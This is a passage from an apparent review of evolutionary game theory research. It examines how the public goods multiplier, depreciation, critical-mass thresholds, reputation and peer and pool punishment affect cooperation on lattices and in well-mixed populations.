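All this assumes that payoffs strongly influence who copies whom. Wang and colleagues prove that when payoffs matter only slightly and players occasionally switch strategy at random, only r(G), the multiplier when the whole group contributes, matters. In a well-mixed population, cooperators are then more common than defectors in the long run if r(G) exceeds the threshold for a constant multiplier. This is because every number of contributing partners counts about equally when averaged over all possible states of the population. The increases in the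 pool from the first contributor to the last add up to the value of a full pool, and the values in between cancel. In a version with punishers, the multiplier of a group of only punishers matters too. By this measure, the third and fourth rows of the table are equally bad for cooperation.

### Depreciation

*Effect of depreciation of the public goods in spatial public goods games* (Shi, Zhuang and Wang, 2011) lowers the multiplier from r to r(n/G)^β when only n of a group's G members contribute. The multiplier stays at r when everyone contributes, and β sets how steeply it falls as members defect.

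A multiplier that falls when fewer players contribute can lower everyone's payoff and still make another contribution worthwhile. Suppose a group of five has three contributors, with r = 4 and β = 1. The multiplier falls to 4 × 3/5 = 2.4, so the pool is worth 7.2 instead of 12, and each player receives 1.44. If a defector now contributes, the multiplier rises to 3.2 and the pool to 12.8. The new contributor receives 2.56, or 1.56 after subtracting its contribution of 1, which is 0.12 more than before. With a constant multiplier of 4, contributing would have left that player 0.2 worse off.

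The simulations used a square lattice on which each player earned income only from the group it hosted. Cooperation rose with r at every β. At a given r, it was highest at an intermediate β, around 1, and the range of β that favored cooperation widened as r increased. At r = 4.5, cooperators formed only small clusters when β was 0.2, spread across the lattice when β was 1, and lost their clusters to defectors when β was 1.8.

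The payoffs may explain this. Suppose a cooperator hosts a group with four contributors and a neighbouring defector hosts one with two. At r = 4.5 without depreciation, the cooperator earns 0.80 more from its own group than the defector earns from its own. The difference is 1.16 with β = 1 and only 0.43 with β = 4. Mild depreciation lowers the defector's payoff more, because its group has fewer contributors. Severe depreciation leaves little to share in any group that contains a defector, including the groups hosted by cooperators at the edge of a cluster.

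Shi and colleagues attribute cooperation to differences in multiplier between groups and to changes in those differences over time. They also note that at β = 1 the initial multipliers follow a bell curve, which they think favours cooperation. But at β = 1 the multiplier is proportional to the number of contributors, and random placement always gives that number a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the curve is weak evidence about the cause.

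### Critical mass

*Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) studies a more abrupt version. If the number of contributors reaches a threshold, every member receives r, as if all had contributed. Otherwise no one receives anything, and cooperators lose the unit they contributed. Contributions above the threshold add nothing. Compared with defecting, a player who contributes gains r − 1 if the contribution brings the group exactly to the threshold and loses 1 otherwise, so defection is not always the best choice even at a low r.

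On the square lattice with groups of five, a threshold of one contributor let a small number of cooperators survive at very low multipliers, where the ordinary game leaves only defectors. At larger multipliers, an intermediate threshold gave the most cooperation. The same happened on a triangular lattice and in groups of up to 25.

Szolnoki and Perc illustrate the reason with groups of 25 at r/G = 0.6:

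- With a threshold of 2, nearly every cooperator is in groups that pay out. Cooperators gain little by clustering, and only a moderate number of them persist among the defectors.
- With a threshold of 17, cooperators outside dense areas die out quickly. Those in dense areas spread, because a defector that takes over a site can cost its surroundings the whole benefit.
- With a threshold of 22, almost no group qualifies at the start, and cooperators are gone after about 100 rounds.

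So the required number of contributors has to be moderate. At a well-chosen threshold, cooperation still rises with r, much as it does in the ordinary game.

### Multipliers that adapt within limits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive and Bounded Investment Returns Promote Cooperation in Spatial Public Goods Games*, let each group's multiplier build up over time. After every round, the multiplier of the group around player x changes according to

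r_x(t + 1) = r_x(t) + α[ρ_x(t) − ρ(t)]

where ρ_x is the fraction of cooperators in the group, ρ the fraction in the whole population and α the strength of the feedback. If the result passes an upper or lower limit, the multiplier stays at that limit. With α = 5, a group with four contributors gains 1.5 per round while half the population cooperates. Once 90 per cent cooperate, the same group is below average and loses 0.5 per round.

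Chen and colleagues first let the multiplier vary between −R and R, starting from 1, with contributions doing damage when it was negative. With R = 4 everyone defected, since cooperators in this version of the game need a multiplier above 4.1 to survive. With R = 10 and strong feedback everyone cooperated. With no limits on the multiplier, cooperation was high, but some defectors always survived. Cooperation was therefore highest at a moderate R.

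Increasing R raises the ceiling and lowers the floor at once, so this is not a peak in the multiplier itself. Cooperation improved when Chen and colleagues raised either limit separately. Removing a ceiling of 10 helped slightly with the floor at −5, and raising the floor helped with the ceiling at 10. The low floor hurts cooperation at large R because groups on the border between cooperators and defectors reach strongly negative multipliers, and cooperators there can no longer advance.

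Another set of runs used a floor of 1 and a ceiling no higher than the group size, G. Every group started at the ceiling, so the average multiplier was never higher than in a game with r fixed at the ceiling. At a ceiling of 4.8, strong feedback led to full cooperation, which a constant multiplier achieves only above 5.4. At 4.2, weak feedback reduced cooperation and stronger feedback raised it to about 80 per cent. Here too, a higher ceiling gave more cooperation. Adaptive multipliers between 1 and G can therefore produce more cooperation than a constant one, but the runs do not show that this range is better than any other.

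The feedback can also run the other way. In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a regulator makes falling returns more likely as cooperation spreads, because resources are limited, and rising returns more likely as cooperation declines. The mix of games stops changing only when the fraction of cooperators is 1/(1 + θ), which does not depend on the multiplier r. Here θ measures how sensitive the regulator is to cooperators relative to defectors. With groups of five, θ = 2 and returns that rise or fall by 40 per cent with each contributor, the equations give a stable mix with one third cooperators at any r between about 5.6 and 8.9. Within that range, a larger multiplier makes groups with falling returns more common but does not change the level of cooperation.

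### Reputation and competition between groups

Other models tie the multiplier to a group's reputation. In *Reputation-based synergy and discounting mechanism promotes cooperation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), each player has a score from 0 to 100 that goes up by 1 when the player contributes and down by 1 when they don't. If a group's average score reaches a threshold, each further contribution is worth a fraction δ more than the one before. If the average is below the threshold, each is worth a fraction δ less. With r = 4 and δ = 0.1, a cooperator in a group with three contributors earns 1.65 if the group's reputation is good and 1.17 if it is bad, compared with 1.40 under a constant multiplier.

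At r = 3.5 and a threshold of 50, cooperators died out without the reputation effect, coexisted with defectors at δ = 0.05 and took over at δ = 0.15. Larger variation and a larger r both helped cooperators throughout. When the threshold was too high, the population went abruptly from full cooperation to full defection.

Some of the benefit of variation may come from a larger average pool. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) points out that as contributors are added, the pool grows without limit under rising returns but levels off under falling ones. With five contributors and δ = 0.3, the pool is worth 9.04r under rising returns and 2.77r under falling ones. An equal mix of the two averages 5.91r, more than the 5r of the ordinary game.

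A simpler rule gives a similar result. *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to each group's multiplier in proportion to the reputation of the player at its centre. Cooperation kept rising as either the basic multiplier or the size of the bonus increased.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation emergence in group population with unequal competitions*, hold the total fixed, so one group's gain is another's loss. Their population has 30 groups of five, and each player belongs to only one group. The total is split equally among all pairs of groups, and the two groups in each pair compete for its portion, dividing it in proportion to how many contributors each had in the previous round. A group with four contributors therefore gets 80 per cent of the portion when it competes with a group that has one. Competition lowered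 the average multiplier at which cooperators survive from about 4 to 2, and the average multiplier at which they take over from about 6 to 4.

When groups competed and copied only along the links of a network, the result depended on how evenly the links were spread among them. If a few central groups had most of the links, cooperators survived at a small average multiplier, but their share stopped growing as the multiplier rose. If the links were spread more evenly, cooperators died out at small multipliers and nearly took over at large ones. Without competition between groups, the links made no difference.

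Central groups enter more contests and collect more of the total, which protects their cooperators when the total is small but keeps payoffs in the outer groups low when it is large. A high multiplier also raises the payoffs of defectors in successful groups, who can then earn more than cooperators elsewhere, leading those cooperators to copy them. Deng and colleagues found that competition could not eliminate these defectors at an average multiplier of 3.5, even when every group was linked to every other. In the long run, groups with four contributors were more common than groups with five.

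Perc (2011), in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, found a comparable limit for inequality between players. He gave players different fixed shares of the pool on two lattices and a random network. Cooperation held up better when the shares were spread evenly over a range than when they followed an exponential distribution, in which a few players receive far more than the rest.

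## The multiplier and the strength of punishment

Players can also make contributing worthwhile by fining those who do not contribute. A fine can partly replace a larger multiplier, because r raises what a contributor gets back and a fine lowers what a defector keeps. In several models of punishment, cooperation is highest at a moderate fine. These models provide much less evidence for the separate claim that cooperation is highest at a moderate r.

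### Peer punishment and pool punishment

In peer punishment, individual players fine the defectors in their groups and pay something each time they do, as people also do in laboratory experiments. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues divide the full fine f and the full punishment cost c by the number of partners in the group. In a group of five, a defector therefore pays f/4 for each partner that punishes, and a punisher pays c/4 for each partner that defects.

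In pool punishment, players pay in advance for an institution that does the punishing, much as taxpayers fund a police force. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) simulates a version in which a pool punisher contributes its unit and also pays c in every group it plays in, whether or not anyone defects. A defector pays a fine f in every group that contains at least one pool punisher.

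Both systems allow second-order free riders, cooperators who contribute but do not punish. Under peer punishment, such a cooperator earns c/4 more than a punisher in the same group for every defector present. Under pool punishment, it earns c more regardless of the number of defectors. Both players contribute one unit and receive the same share of the pool, so increasing the multiplier r does not change either difference.

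### Trading the fine against the multiplier

Suppose that the other four members of a group all contribute and punish. A player who defects saves 1 unit, loses the r/5 that its own contribution would have returned, and pays the fine. Contributing is therefore the better choice once

f > 1 − r/5

If only some of the partners punish, the full fine f has to be larger, because the defector pays only part of it. The table gives the required f when all the other members contribute.

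| Multiplier r | All four punish | Two punish | One punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Under pool punishment, a single punisher triggers the whole fine, so the figures for four peer punishers apply to one or more pool punishers. In that column, each unit increase in r lowers the fine needed by 0.2 units, and above r = 5 a player earns more by contributing even if nobody punishes.

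This trade-off applies only to players who compare their own two options. For players who copy successful members of their own group, r has no effect. A lone defector among four peer punishers earns 1 + c/4 − f more than each of them, so at every r the fine f must exceed 1 + c/4 to make the defector earn less. As in the game without punishment, the multiplier affects imitators only when they compare themselves with players whose groups differ from their own.

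### Well-mixed populations: the starting share decides

In a well-mixed population, Helbing and colleagues expect punishment to fail whenever the multiplier r is below the group size. Cooperators who do not punish displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the cooperators. In more recent calculations, everyone may still end up defecting, but cooperation can last if enough players contribute or punish at the start.

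Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, begin with the simplest case, in which every cooperator also punishes. If a fraction x of a large population cooperates, a cooperator's lead over a defector in groups of five is

r/5 − 1 + fx − c(1 − x)

The lead grows with x, because each additional cooperator adds to the fines that defectors pay and leaves fewer defectors to punish. Cooperation takes over if the starting share exceeds

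x* = (1 − r/5 + c)/(f + c)

and otherwise dies out. Feng and colleagues state the fine and the cost per punisher and per defector, so their figures have to be multiplied by four to give f and c. With c = 0.4, which is one of their settings, the formula gives these minimum starting shares:

| Multiplier r | f = 0.8 | f = 1.6 | f = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 22% |
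| 4 | 50% | 30% | 17% |

Raising either r or the fine f helps cooperation at every value of the other, so neither has a best intermediate value. The outcome also depends strongly on the punishment cost c. With r = 4 and f = 3.2, a population that starts with 20 per cent cooperators reaches full cooperation if c is 0.4. If c is 2, the threshold is 42 per cent, so cooperation fails even from a start of 40 per cent.

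The same equation implies hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the population's history. Full cooperation is stable when r is above 5(1 − f), and full defection is stable when r is below 5(1 + c). With f and c both at 0.4, these limits are 3 and 7. If r rises slowly in a population of defectors, cooperation cannot spread until r reaches 7, but once everyone cooperates, r can fall to 3 before cooperation collapses. Punishment therefore helps established cooperators persist below r = 5, but it raises the multiplier that cooperation needs to spread among defectors, because the first few cooperators lose payoff by punishing almost everyone they meet.

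*Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) reports this kind of lag in a well-mixed game whose players contribute and punish with certain probabilities. Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, also found that well-mixed populations change from defection to cooperation as r increases. Without punishment, the change required a significantly higher r. Frequent mutations also made cooperation harder to establish.

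Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, added cooperators who do not punish. Full defection is then stable at any r below 5, whatever the fine. A population in which everybody contributes is also stable, provided that the share of punishers in it is at least

(1 − r/5)/f

This is the same condition as in the previous subsection, because a defector who appears in such a population loses on average f times the share of punishers. With f = 0.4, punishers must make up 75 per cent of the population at r = 3.5, 35 per cent at r = 4.3 and 10 per cent at r = 4.8. At r = 3 or below, no share is large enough. The punishment cost does not appear in the formula because punishers bear it only when there are defectors to punish.

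The arrangement is fragile for the same reason. Once everyone contributes, punishers and other cooperators earn the same, so no payoff advantage keeps the share of punishers above the minimum. If a defector then appears, punishing it lowers the punishers' payoffs but not those of the other cooperators.

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki mainly studied multipliers that rise with the number of contributors. They compared one that follows the share of contributors in the whole population with one that follows the share in the player's own group. If r is 3.5 when nobody contributes and 4 when everybody does, and f = 0.4, the minimum share of punishers falls from 75 per cent to 50 per cent with the population version and to 30 per cent with the group version. The group version lowers the minimum further because a player who defects reduces its own group's multiplier, and so loses more than the return on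 its own unit. If the group multiplier runs from 4.3 to 4.8, full cooperation is stable without any punishers.

Feng and colleagues then divided the population into two camps whose cooperators punish only defectors from the other camp. Groups still form at random. Full cooperation is then stable only if r is high enough for the camp whose defectors are punished less. Suppose the camps make up 40 and 60 per cent of the population and f is 1.6 for both. Only the 40 per cent of players in the smaller camp punish defectors in the larger one, so a defector there loses 0.64 on average, and r must exceed 5 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.8.

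If one camp fines half as much as the other, the required multiplier depends on which camp is larger. When the strict camp has 30 per cent of the players, r must exceed 2.6. When it has 60 per cent, r must exceed 3.4, because most players then face fines only from the lenient camp. In the example that Feng and colleagues simulate, with r = 3, their formulas show that full cooperation remains stable under unequal fines, but the population starts with too few cooperators to reach it. The formulas therefore don't support their conclusion that cooperation inevitably collapses once punishment is unfair.

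### Punishing cooperators on a lattice

When players have fixed neighbours, the outcome depends much less on the starting conditions. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues placed equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and one kind of punisher at random on square lattices of 400 to 3,000 players a side. They ran the simulations for up to a million rounds, with summed payoffs and K = 0.5 as before. The resulting phase diagrams show which strategies survive at each combination of fine and punishment cost. The published diagrams are for r = 3.8, just above the value of 3.74 at which cooperators can survive without punishment. At r = 3.8, defectors outnumber cooperators about two to one if nobody punishes.

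When the punishers also contribute, cooperation rises steadily with the fine, although a very small fine changes nothing. At a threshold, punishing cooperators abruptly replace the ordinary cooperators and share the lattice with defectors. Defectors then become rarer as the fine increases, and with c = 0.1 the last of them disappear at f = 0.326. Larger fines have no further effect. If c is above about 0.65, there is no mixed stage, and the lattice goes directly to having only punishing cooperators.

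Such a small fine can work because many players share the cost of imposing it. A lone defector inside a block of punishers belongs to five groups and pays 5f, while each of its four neighbours pays only c/2. On a straight border between a block of punishers and a block of defectors, the benefit is smaller. The punisher's lead over the defector facing it is

11r/5 − 5 + 7(f − c)/4

The last term is punishment's contribution, so punishing increases the lead on such a border only if the fine exceeds the cost. Raising r by one unit increases the lead as much as raising the fine by 1.26 units. Real borders are more ragged than this, so the formula does not predict the thresholds in the simulations, but it shows why smaller fines can be enough on a lattice when r is larger.

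On a lattice, punishers also displace second-order free riders, the cooperators who do not punish, without having to outcompete them directly. These free riders are the harder problem in a well-mixed population. In the first rounds, defectors spread almost everywhere and leave small islands of cooperators and punishers. Inside an island there are no defectors, so both kinds earn the same and copy each other at random, and in a small island one kind soon takes over by chance. Islands of ordinary cooperators and islands of punishers then compete with the defectors separately. The punishers do better and occupy the territory that ordinary cooperators lose.

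Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, let four strategies compete at once by including both punishing cooperators, whom they call moralists, and defectors who punish other defectors, whom they call immoralists. They drew phase diagrams for three multipliers and needed up to ten million rounds for some combinations. The broad pattern was:

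| Multiplier r | Small fine or high cost | Intermediate values | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Defectors only | No broad mixed region | Punishing cooperators only |
| 3.5 | Defectors only | Punishing cooperators with defectors | Punishing cooperators only |
| 4.4 | Ordinary cooperators with defectors | Punishing cooperators with defectors | Punishing cooperators only |

As the multiplier r increased, punishing cooperators needed a lower ratio of fine to cost to take over. At every r, a large enough fine let them do so.

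In one run by Helbing and colleagues at r = 4.4, with f and c both at 0.1, punishers displaced ordinary cooperators slowly. Defectors were the most common strategy after 10 rounds, and ordinary cooperators were the most common after 100. By round 500, ordinary cooperators and punishers occupied separate areas with defectors in between. By round 2,000, the ordinary cooperators were gone, and a few defectors survived among a large majority of punishers. If the run had stopped after 100 rounds, the ordinary cooperators, who are second-order free riders, would have appeared to be winning. When Helbing and colleagues raised the cost to 0.3 at the same r and fine, ordinary cooperators and defectors coexisted instead.

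The multiplier affects second-order free riders, the ordinary cooperators who do not punish, by changing how well they compete with defectors. At r = 2.0 or 3.5, ordinary cooperators could not survive even without punishers, so defectors eliminate them and punishing cooperators then face the defectors alone. At r = 3.8 or 4.4, ordinary cooperators could coexist with defectors, but they still lose ground faster than the punishers do.

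If the fine is high enough to wipe out the defectors early, the remaining punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same, and which of them spreads depends on chance. Large areas of each then change very slowly. Helbing and colleagues found that punishers still win eventually, because they are already in the majority when the last defectors disappear. A low rate of mutation speeds this up by producing new defectors, who put the ordinary cooperators at a disadvantage again.

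Above r = 5.49, cooperators eliminate defectors without help, so punishment no longer has a function and gives punishers no advantage over cooperators who do not punish. Punishing can therefore spread best at a moderate multiplier, even though cooperation is complete at a high one.

The outcome does not seem to depend much on the square lattice with groups of five. Helbing and colleagues also saw punishers crowd out ordinary cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25, and obtained similar results on random networks where everyone had four neighbours. They expect the well-mixed result to return in very large groups.

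*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025), a more recent lattice study that also uses four strategies, finds an effect in the same direction when it compares r = 2.5 with r = 4.0. Cooperation collapses without punishment at r = 2.5, whereas cooperators and defectors coexist at small fines at r = 4.0, and all the boundaries in the diagram lie at smaller fines than they do at r = 2.5. The study also proposes punishing only where cooperators and defectors meet, which eliminated defectors at fines 10 to 20 per cent lower than uniform punishment required.

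### Defectors who punish other defectors

Helbing and colleagues also replaced the punishing cooperators with punishing defectors, who do not contribute themselves, again at r = 3.8. As the fine increased, cooperation jumped at a threshold, reached a maximum, and then fell back to the level without punishment, instead of rising steadily as it had with punishing cooperators.

Punishing defectors cannot survive alone because they need cooperators to exploit. They also pay to punish and are fined by one another, so ordinary defectors do better in the same surroundings. But punishing defectors and cooperators both gain when they are mixed in the right proportion. The fines keep ordinary defectors out, which protects the cooperators, and the cooperators' contributions support the punishers. Helbing and colleagues observed this mixture spreading across the lattice with an almost constant ratio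 between the two strategies.

A higher fine strengthens the mixture at first, but beyond a certain point the punishing defectors lose so much to each other's fines that they become too rare to protect the cooperators. With c = 0.01, ordinary defectors return when f exceeds 2.167, and the punishing defectors disappear when it exceeds 3.878. Above that value the lattice behaves as if the fine were zero, because no punishers remain to impose it.

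The mixture also depends on r. At r = 3.8, punishing defectors survive only if the punishment cost is below 0.095. This limit falls as r rises and reaches zero near r = 4.7. Helbing and colleagues explain that a large multiplier keeps all defectors rare, including those who punish, so the necessary proportion never forms. A larger r therefore harms punishing defectors, but it helps punishing cooperators by lowering the ratio of fine to cost they require.

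With all four strategies present, punishing defectors matter only in a very small parameter region. At r = 3.5, with f = 0.12 and c = 0.005, punishing defectors and punishing cooperators drove out the ordinary defectors in about 12,000 rounds and then coexisted. Raising either the fine or the cost ends this coexistence, because a higher fine hurts the punishing defectors directly and a higher cost makes punishing others reduce their payoff too much.

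### Pool punishment and cycles

Pool punishers are at a disadvantage compared with peer punishers because they keep paying when there is nobody to punish. In an area without defectors, ordinary cooperators therefore always displace them. Defectors can then invade the cooperators, and pool punishers can invade the defectors if the fine is high enough. The three strategies replace one another in a cycle on the lattice, much as cooperators, defectors and loners do in the voluntary game. Szolnoki and colleagues mapped the results at r = 2.0, 3.5 and 3.8, using the same group size, updating rule and noise as the studies of peer punishment.

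At r = 2.0 and a low punishment cost of 0.01, the outcome changes three times as the fine increases. Only defectors survive at the lowest fines. As the fine rises, pool punishers first coexist with defectors in compact clusters, then take over completely, and finally enter a cycle with defectors and ordinary cooperators. The cycle appears because higher fines weaken the defectors, which lets ordinary cooperators survive among the punishers and spread at their expense. Within the cycle, pool punishers become rarer as the fine rises and more common as the cost of punishing rises.

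At r = 3.5 and the same cost, pool punishers never take over completely. Their coexistence with defectors turns directly into a cycle. At a higher cost of 0.4, Szolnoki and colleagues found four stages between defectors only and the three-strategy cycle:

- Pool punishers coexist with defectors.
- When the fine is between 0.607 and 0.660, ordinary cooperators, defectors, and mixed areas of defectors and punishers displace one another in a cycle.
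- Ordinary cooperators die out, and pool punishers coexist with defectors again. The defectors become rarer as the fine rises.
- When the fine is just below 1.30, the cycle's swings grow until one strategy dies out. If the cooperators go first, the punishers win, and if the punishers go first, the defectors do.

At r = 3.8, cooperators and defectors coexist without punishment, and pool punishers disappear if the fine is too low. At a somewhat higher fine, pool punishers suddenly replace the ordinary cooperators, for the same reason that peer punishers do, and the share of contributors then rises with the fine. At still higher fines, the ordinary cooperators return and a cycle begins. When the cost of punishing is 0.1, raising the fine further brings back the coexistence of cooperators and defectors without punishers. Defection is least common at the upper end of the range where pool punishers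 and defectors coexist, so a moderate fine works best. If the cost of punishing is too high, pool punishers cannot survive at r = 3.8 at any fine.

The boundary below which only defectors survive has a simple form. Szolnoki and colleagues report that, with little noise, it approaches a straight line on which the affordable cost rises by 4/5 of a unit per unit of fine. The payoffs on a straight border give the same slope. A pool punisher there pays c in all five of its groups, while the defector facing it has punishers in four of its five groups and pays 4f. The punisher's lead is

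11r/5 − 5 + 4f − 5c

so a unit of fine makes up for 4/5 of a unit of cost. A larger r shifts the line towards smaller fines, as the simulations also show.

Simulations of these cycles can easily give the wrong result on small grids. At r = 2.0, with c = 0.1 and f = 0.79, a random start on a grid of 390 players a side ended with only pool punishers. When Szolnoki and colleagues started the same grid with large blocks of each strategy, it settled into the cycle, which then invaded an area of pool punishers. From a random start, the grid needed more than 1,500 players a side to produce the correct result. A smaller one would have shown full cooperation, although a minority of defectors in fact persists.

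### A formula for the critical fine

Phase diagrams have to be simulated point by point. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derived equations for any number of strategies on networks where everyone has k neighbours. Like the usual formulas for regular networks, the equations assume that payoffs influence copying only slightly. They average the payoffs over every way a player's k neighbours can be divided among the strategies. Because copying is nearly random, the clusters that strategies form do not depend on the payoffs, so these averages can be calculated.

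For players who compare themselves with one neighbour, the ordinary game then has the same threshold on a network as in a well-mixed population, r = k + 1. Any cooperation below this value must come from punishment. With four neighbours and the same f and c as before, peer punishment always eliminates the defectors, whatever the starting mix, if

f > (4/3)(5 − r) + (17/3)c

For pool punishment, the lattice can no longer end up with defectors only if

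f > (5 − r)/2 + (5/2)c

Both critical fines fall linearly as r rises, by 1.33 per unit of r for peer punishment and by 0.5 for pool punishment. The table lists their values for c = 0.1, along with the lower fine at which peer punishment starts to work if enough players contribute and punish at the start.

| Multiplier r | Peer punishment can work above | Peer punishment always works above | Pool punishment always prevents full defection above |
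|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 3.23 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.90 | 0.75 |

In a well-mixed population, the outcome depends on the starting mix however large the fine. But peer punishment begins to work there at slightly lower fines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at these multipliers. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki point out that a network hinders punishers when fines are mild and helps them when fines are severe. The fine at which the network begins to help is 2(1 − r/5) + c, which also falls as r increases.

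The theory predicts the same outcomes as the simulations, with one exception, but larger fines. At r = 3.8 and c = 0.1, the predicted fine needed to eliminate defectors is about 2.17, compared with 0.326 in the lattice simulations. This is unsurprising because, without punishment, cooperators survive at r = 3.74 on the simulated lattice but need r = 5 in the theory. The exception concerns pool punishment, for which the theory has no state with punishers only, because ordinary cooperators are always present to displace them. When payoffs strongly influence copying, however, defectors can eliminate the ordinary cooperators first, so punishers can be the only strategy left.

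### A best fine or a best multiplier?

The clearest evidence that a moderate value is best for cooperation concerns the fine. At r = 3.8, cooperation peaks at an intermediate fine both when defectors do the punishing and under pool punishment. *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies* (2015) reports that, on a lattice at r = 3.5 where every cooperator punishes with the same probability, cooperation first rises and then falls as either the fine or that probability increases. All these comparisons hold r constant, so they don't show whether r itself has a best value.

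In *A punishment mechanism in the spatial public goods game with continuous strategies* (2020), players choose how much to contribute, and the members of a group punish those who give least. At a given multiplier r, a larger fine raises cooperation if the punished are a minority of the group and lowers it if they are the majority.

In studies that do vary r, cooperation generally rises with it. In *Promoting cooperation by punishing minority* (Yang and Chen, 2018), the majority in each group punishes the minority, whichever strategy the majority has. With no fine or a small one, cooperation increased smoothly with r. With a large fine, it jumped from zero to complete cooperation at a critical r. In the well-mixed models of 2025 and 2026, a larger r always reduces the share of cooperators or punishers needed at the start. With peer punishers who contribute, the lattice diagrams shift towards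 smaller fines as r rises.

Defectors who punish are a possible exception. If cooperation on a lattice relies on their partnership with cooperators, raising r towards 4.7 breaks up that partnership, and cooperation might dip before the higher return makes up for the loss. This is a conjecture, because Helbing and colleagues plotted the cooperation level against the fine, not against r.

The diagrams for pool punishment include a case where a higher multiplier reduces cooperation, although Szolnoki and colleagues do not present it that way. At a cost of 0.01 and r = 2.0, there is a range of fines at which pool punishers take over and everyone contributes. At r = 3.5 and the same cost, some defectors survive at every fine, so cooperation in that range is no longer complete. The difference comes from the second-order free riders. At r = 2.0 defectors eliminate them, which leaves the punishers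 without a rival that can undercut them. At r = 3.5 the second-order free riders can survive by moving into areas that the punishers have cleared, and defectors return with them.

This is the only result among these studies that supports the claim about r, and it has limits. Szolnoki and colleagues examined three multipliers, so their diagrams do not show where the decline begins. The diagrams also do not show how many defectors remain in the same range of fines at r = 3.5. Cooperation must become complete again at a high enough r, since cooperators eliminate defectors on their own when r exceeds 5.49. Complete cooperation at r = 2.0 also depends on the ordinary cooperators staying extinct. A single ordinary cooperator reintroduced among the pool punishers would earn 0.01 more than they do in each group, so its strategy would tend to spread.

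The players would not necessarily prefer the smaller multiplier. Each contribution produces a net gain for the group of 1 at r = 2.0 and 2.5 at r = 3.5. Before fines and punishment costs, a population therefore earns as much at r = 3.5 with 40 per cent of its players contributing as it does at r = 2.0 with all of them contributing. In Shimao and Nakamaru's model of punishment, a larger r can harm contributors in a different way, by strengthening their rivals.

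## When raising the multiplier helps a player's rivals

Simulations by Shimao and Nakamaru give the clearest case in which a larger multiplier r lowers cooperation among players who can punish. In their model, a contribution helps keep alive the players whose sites the contributor's offspring could otherwise take over.

### Groups of four and adjustable punishment

The model has 2,500 players on a 50 by 50 lattice. Each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and belongs to the four two-by-two blocks of sites that contain it. Each block is a group, so the group size G is 4, and above r = 4 a player gets back more than it contributes. Players can give any amount between 0 and 1 to each group, so the cooperation level here is the average contribution.

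The members of each group then punish one another. Every player inherits a severity, a threshold and a strictness. To punish a partner who contributed x, it pays

severity × exp[−(x / threshold)^strictness]

and the partner loses β times as much, where β is the efficiency of punishment. Strictness sets how abruptly punishment stops once a contribution passes the threshold. The table gives the punisher's cost for a severity of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

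| Partner's contribution | Graduated punishment (strictness 2) | Strict punishment (strictness 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

Strategies change through deaths and births:

1. The program picks a player at random and adds up its score s from its four groups.
2. The player dies with probability c × exp(−d × s), so a higher score makes death less likely.
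3. If it dies, one of its eight neighbours, picked at random whatever its score, fills the site with an offspring. The offspring inherits the parent's contribution and punishment traits, with occasional small mutations.

The same steps can describe learning, in which a player with a low score gives up its behaviour and copies a random neighbour. Shimao and Nakamaru (2010), in *公共財ゲームにおける罰の厳格性と空間構造からの影響*, an earlier Japanese-language report on the model, set c to 0.5 and d to 0.01. With these values, a player with a score of zero dies in half of its turns. If everybody contributes fully at r = 3, each player scores 8 and dies in 46 per cent of its turns. A single punishment at full severity with β = 10 takes 10 off the score, which raises the risk for a player with a score of zero from 50 to 55 per cent. Contributions therefore affect survival much less than punishment does.

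For comparison, Shimao and Nakamaru also ran a version with random matching, in which the program draws eight opponents from the whole population each turn. If the chosen player dies, one of those eight replaces it.

### Lower contributions at a higher multiplier

Every run started without contributions or punishment and lasted a million generations, and the published figures are averages of 50 runs. When players could not punish, contributions on the lattice rose slightly at r = 4 but not at lower values, and under random matching they did not rise at any r. At r = 3 the average contribution ended at 0.06 on the lattice and 0.04 under random matching.

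Punishment changed this completely. With r = 3 and β = 10, the 2010 report gives these average contributions:

| | Graduated punishment (strictness 2) | Strict punishment (strictness 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Random matching | 0.82 | 0.49 |

When strictness could evolve too, it reached about 9.2 on the lattice and 3.0 under random matching, and contributions reached about 0.89 in both. Neighbours on a lattice meet repeatedly, so a player can escape strict punishment by contributing slightly more than its neighbours' thresholds, and contributions rise as the thresholds do. Players who meet strangers cannot adjust like this, and strict punishers often take the full payoff loss from punishing and gain nothing. Punishment raises contributions only if it depends on them. With a strictness of zero, everybody receives the same punishment, and contributions on the lattice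 stayed at 0.07.

Shimao and Nakamaru then varied r and β together. Contributions and the severity of punishment were both higher when r was smaller, on the lattice and under random matching. High levels of both also required efficient punishment, and β had to be higher under random matching than on the lattice. Shimao and Nakamaru present the results as colour maps, without critical values for r or β, and do not report a peak in cooperation at a moderate r.

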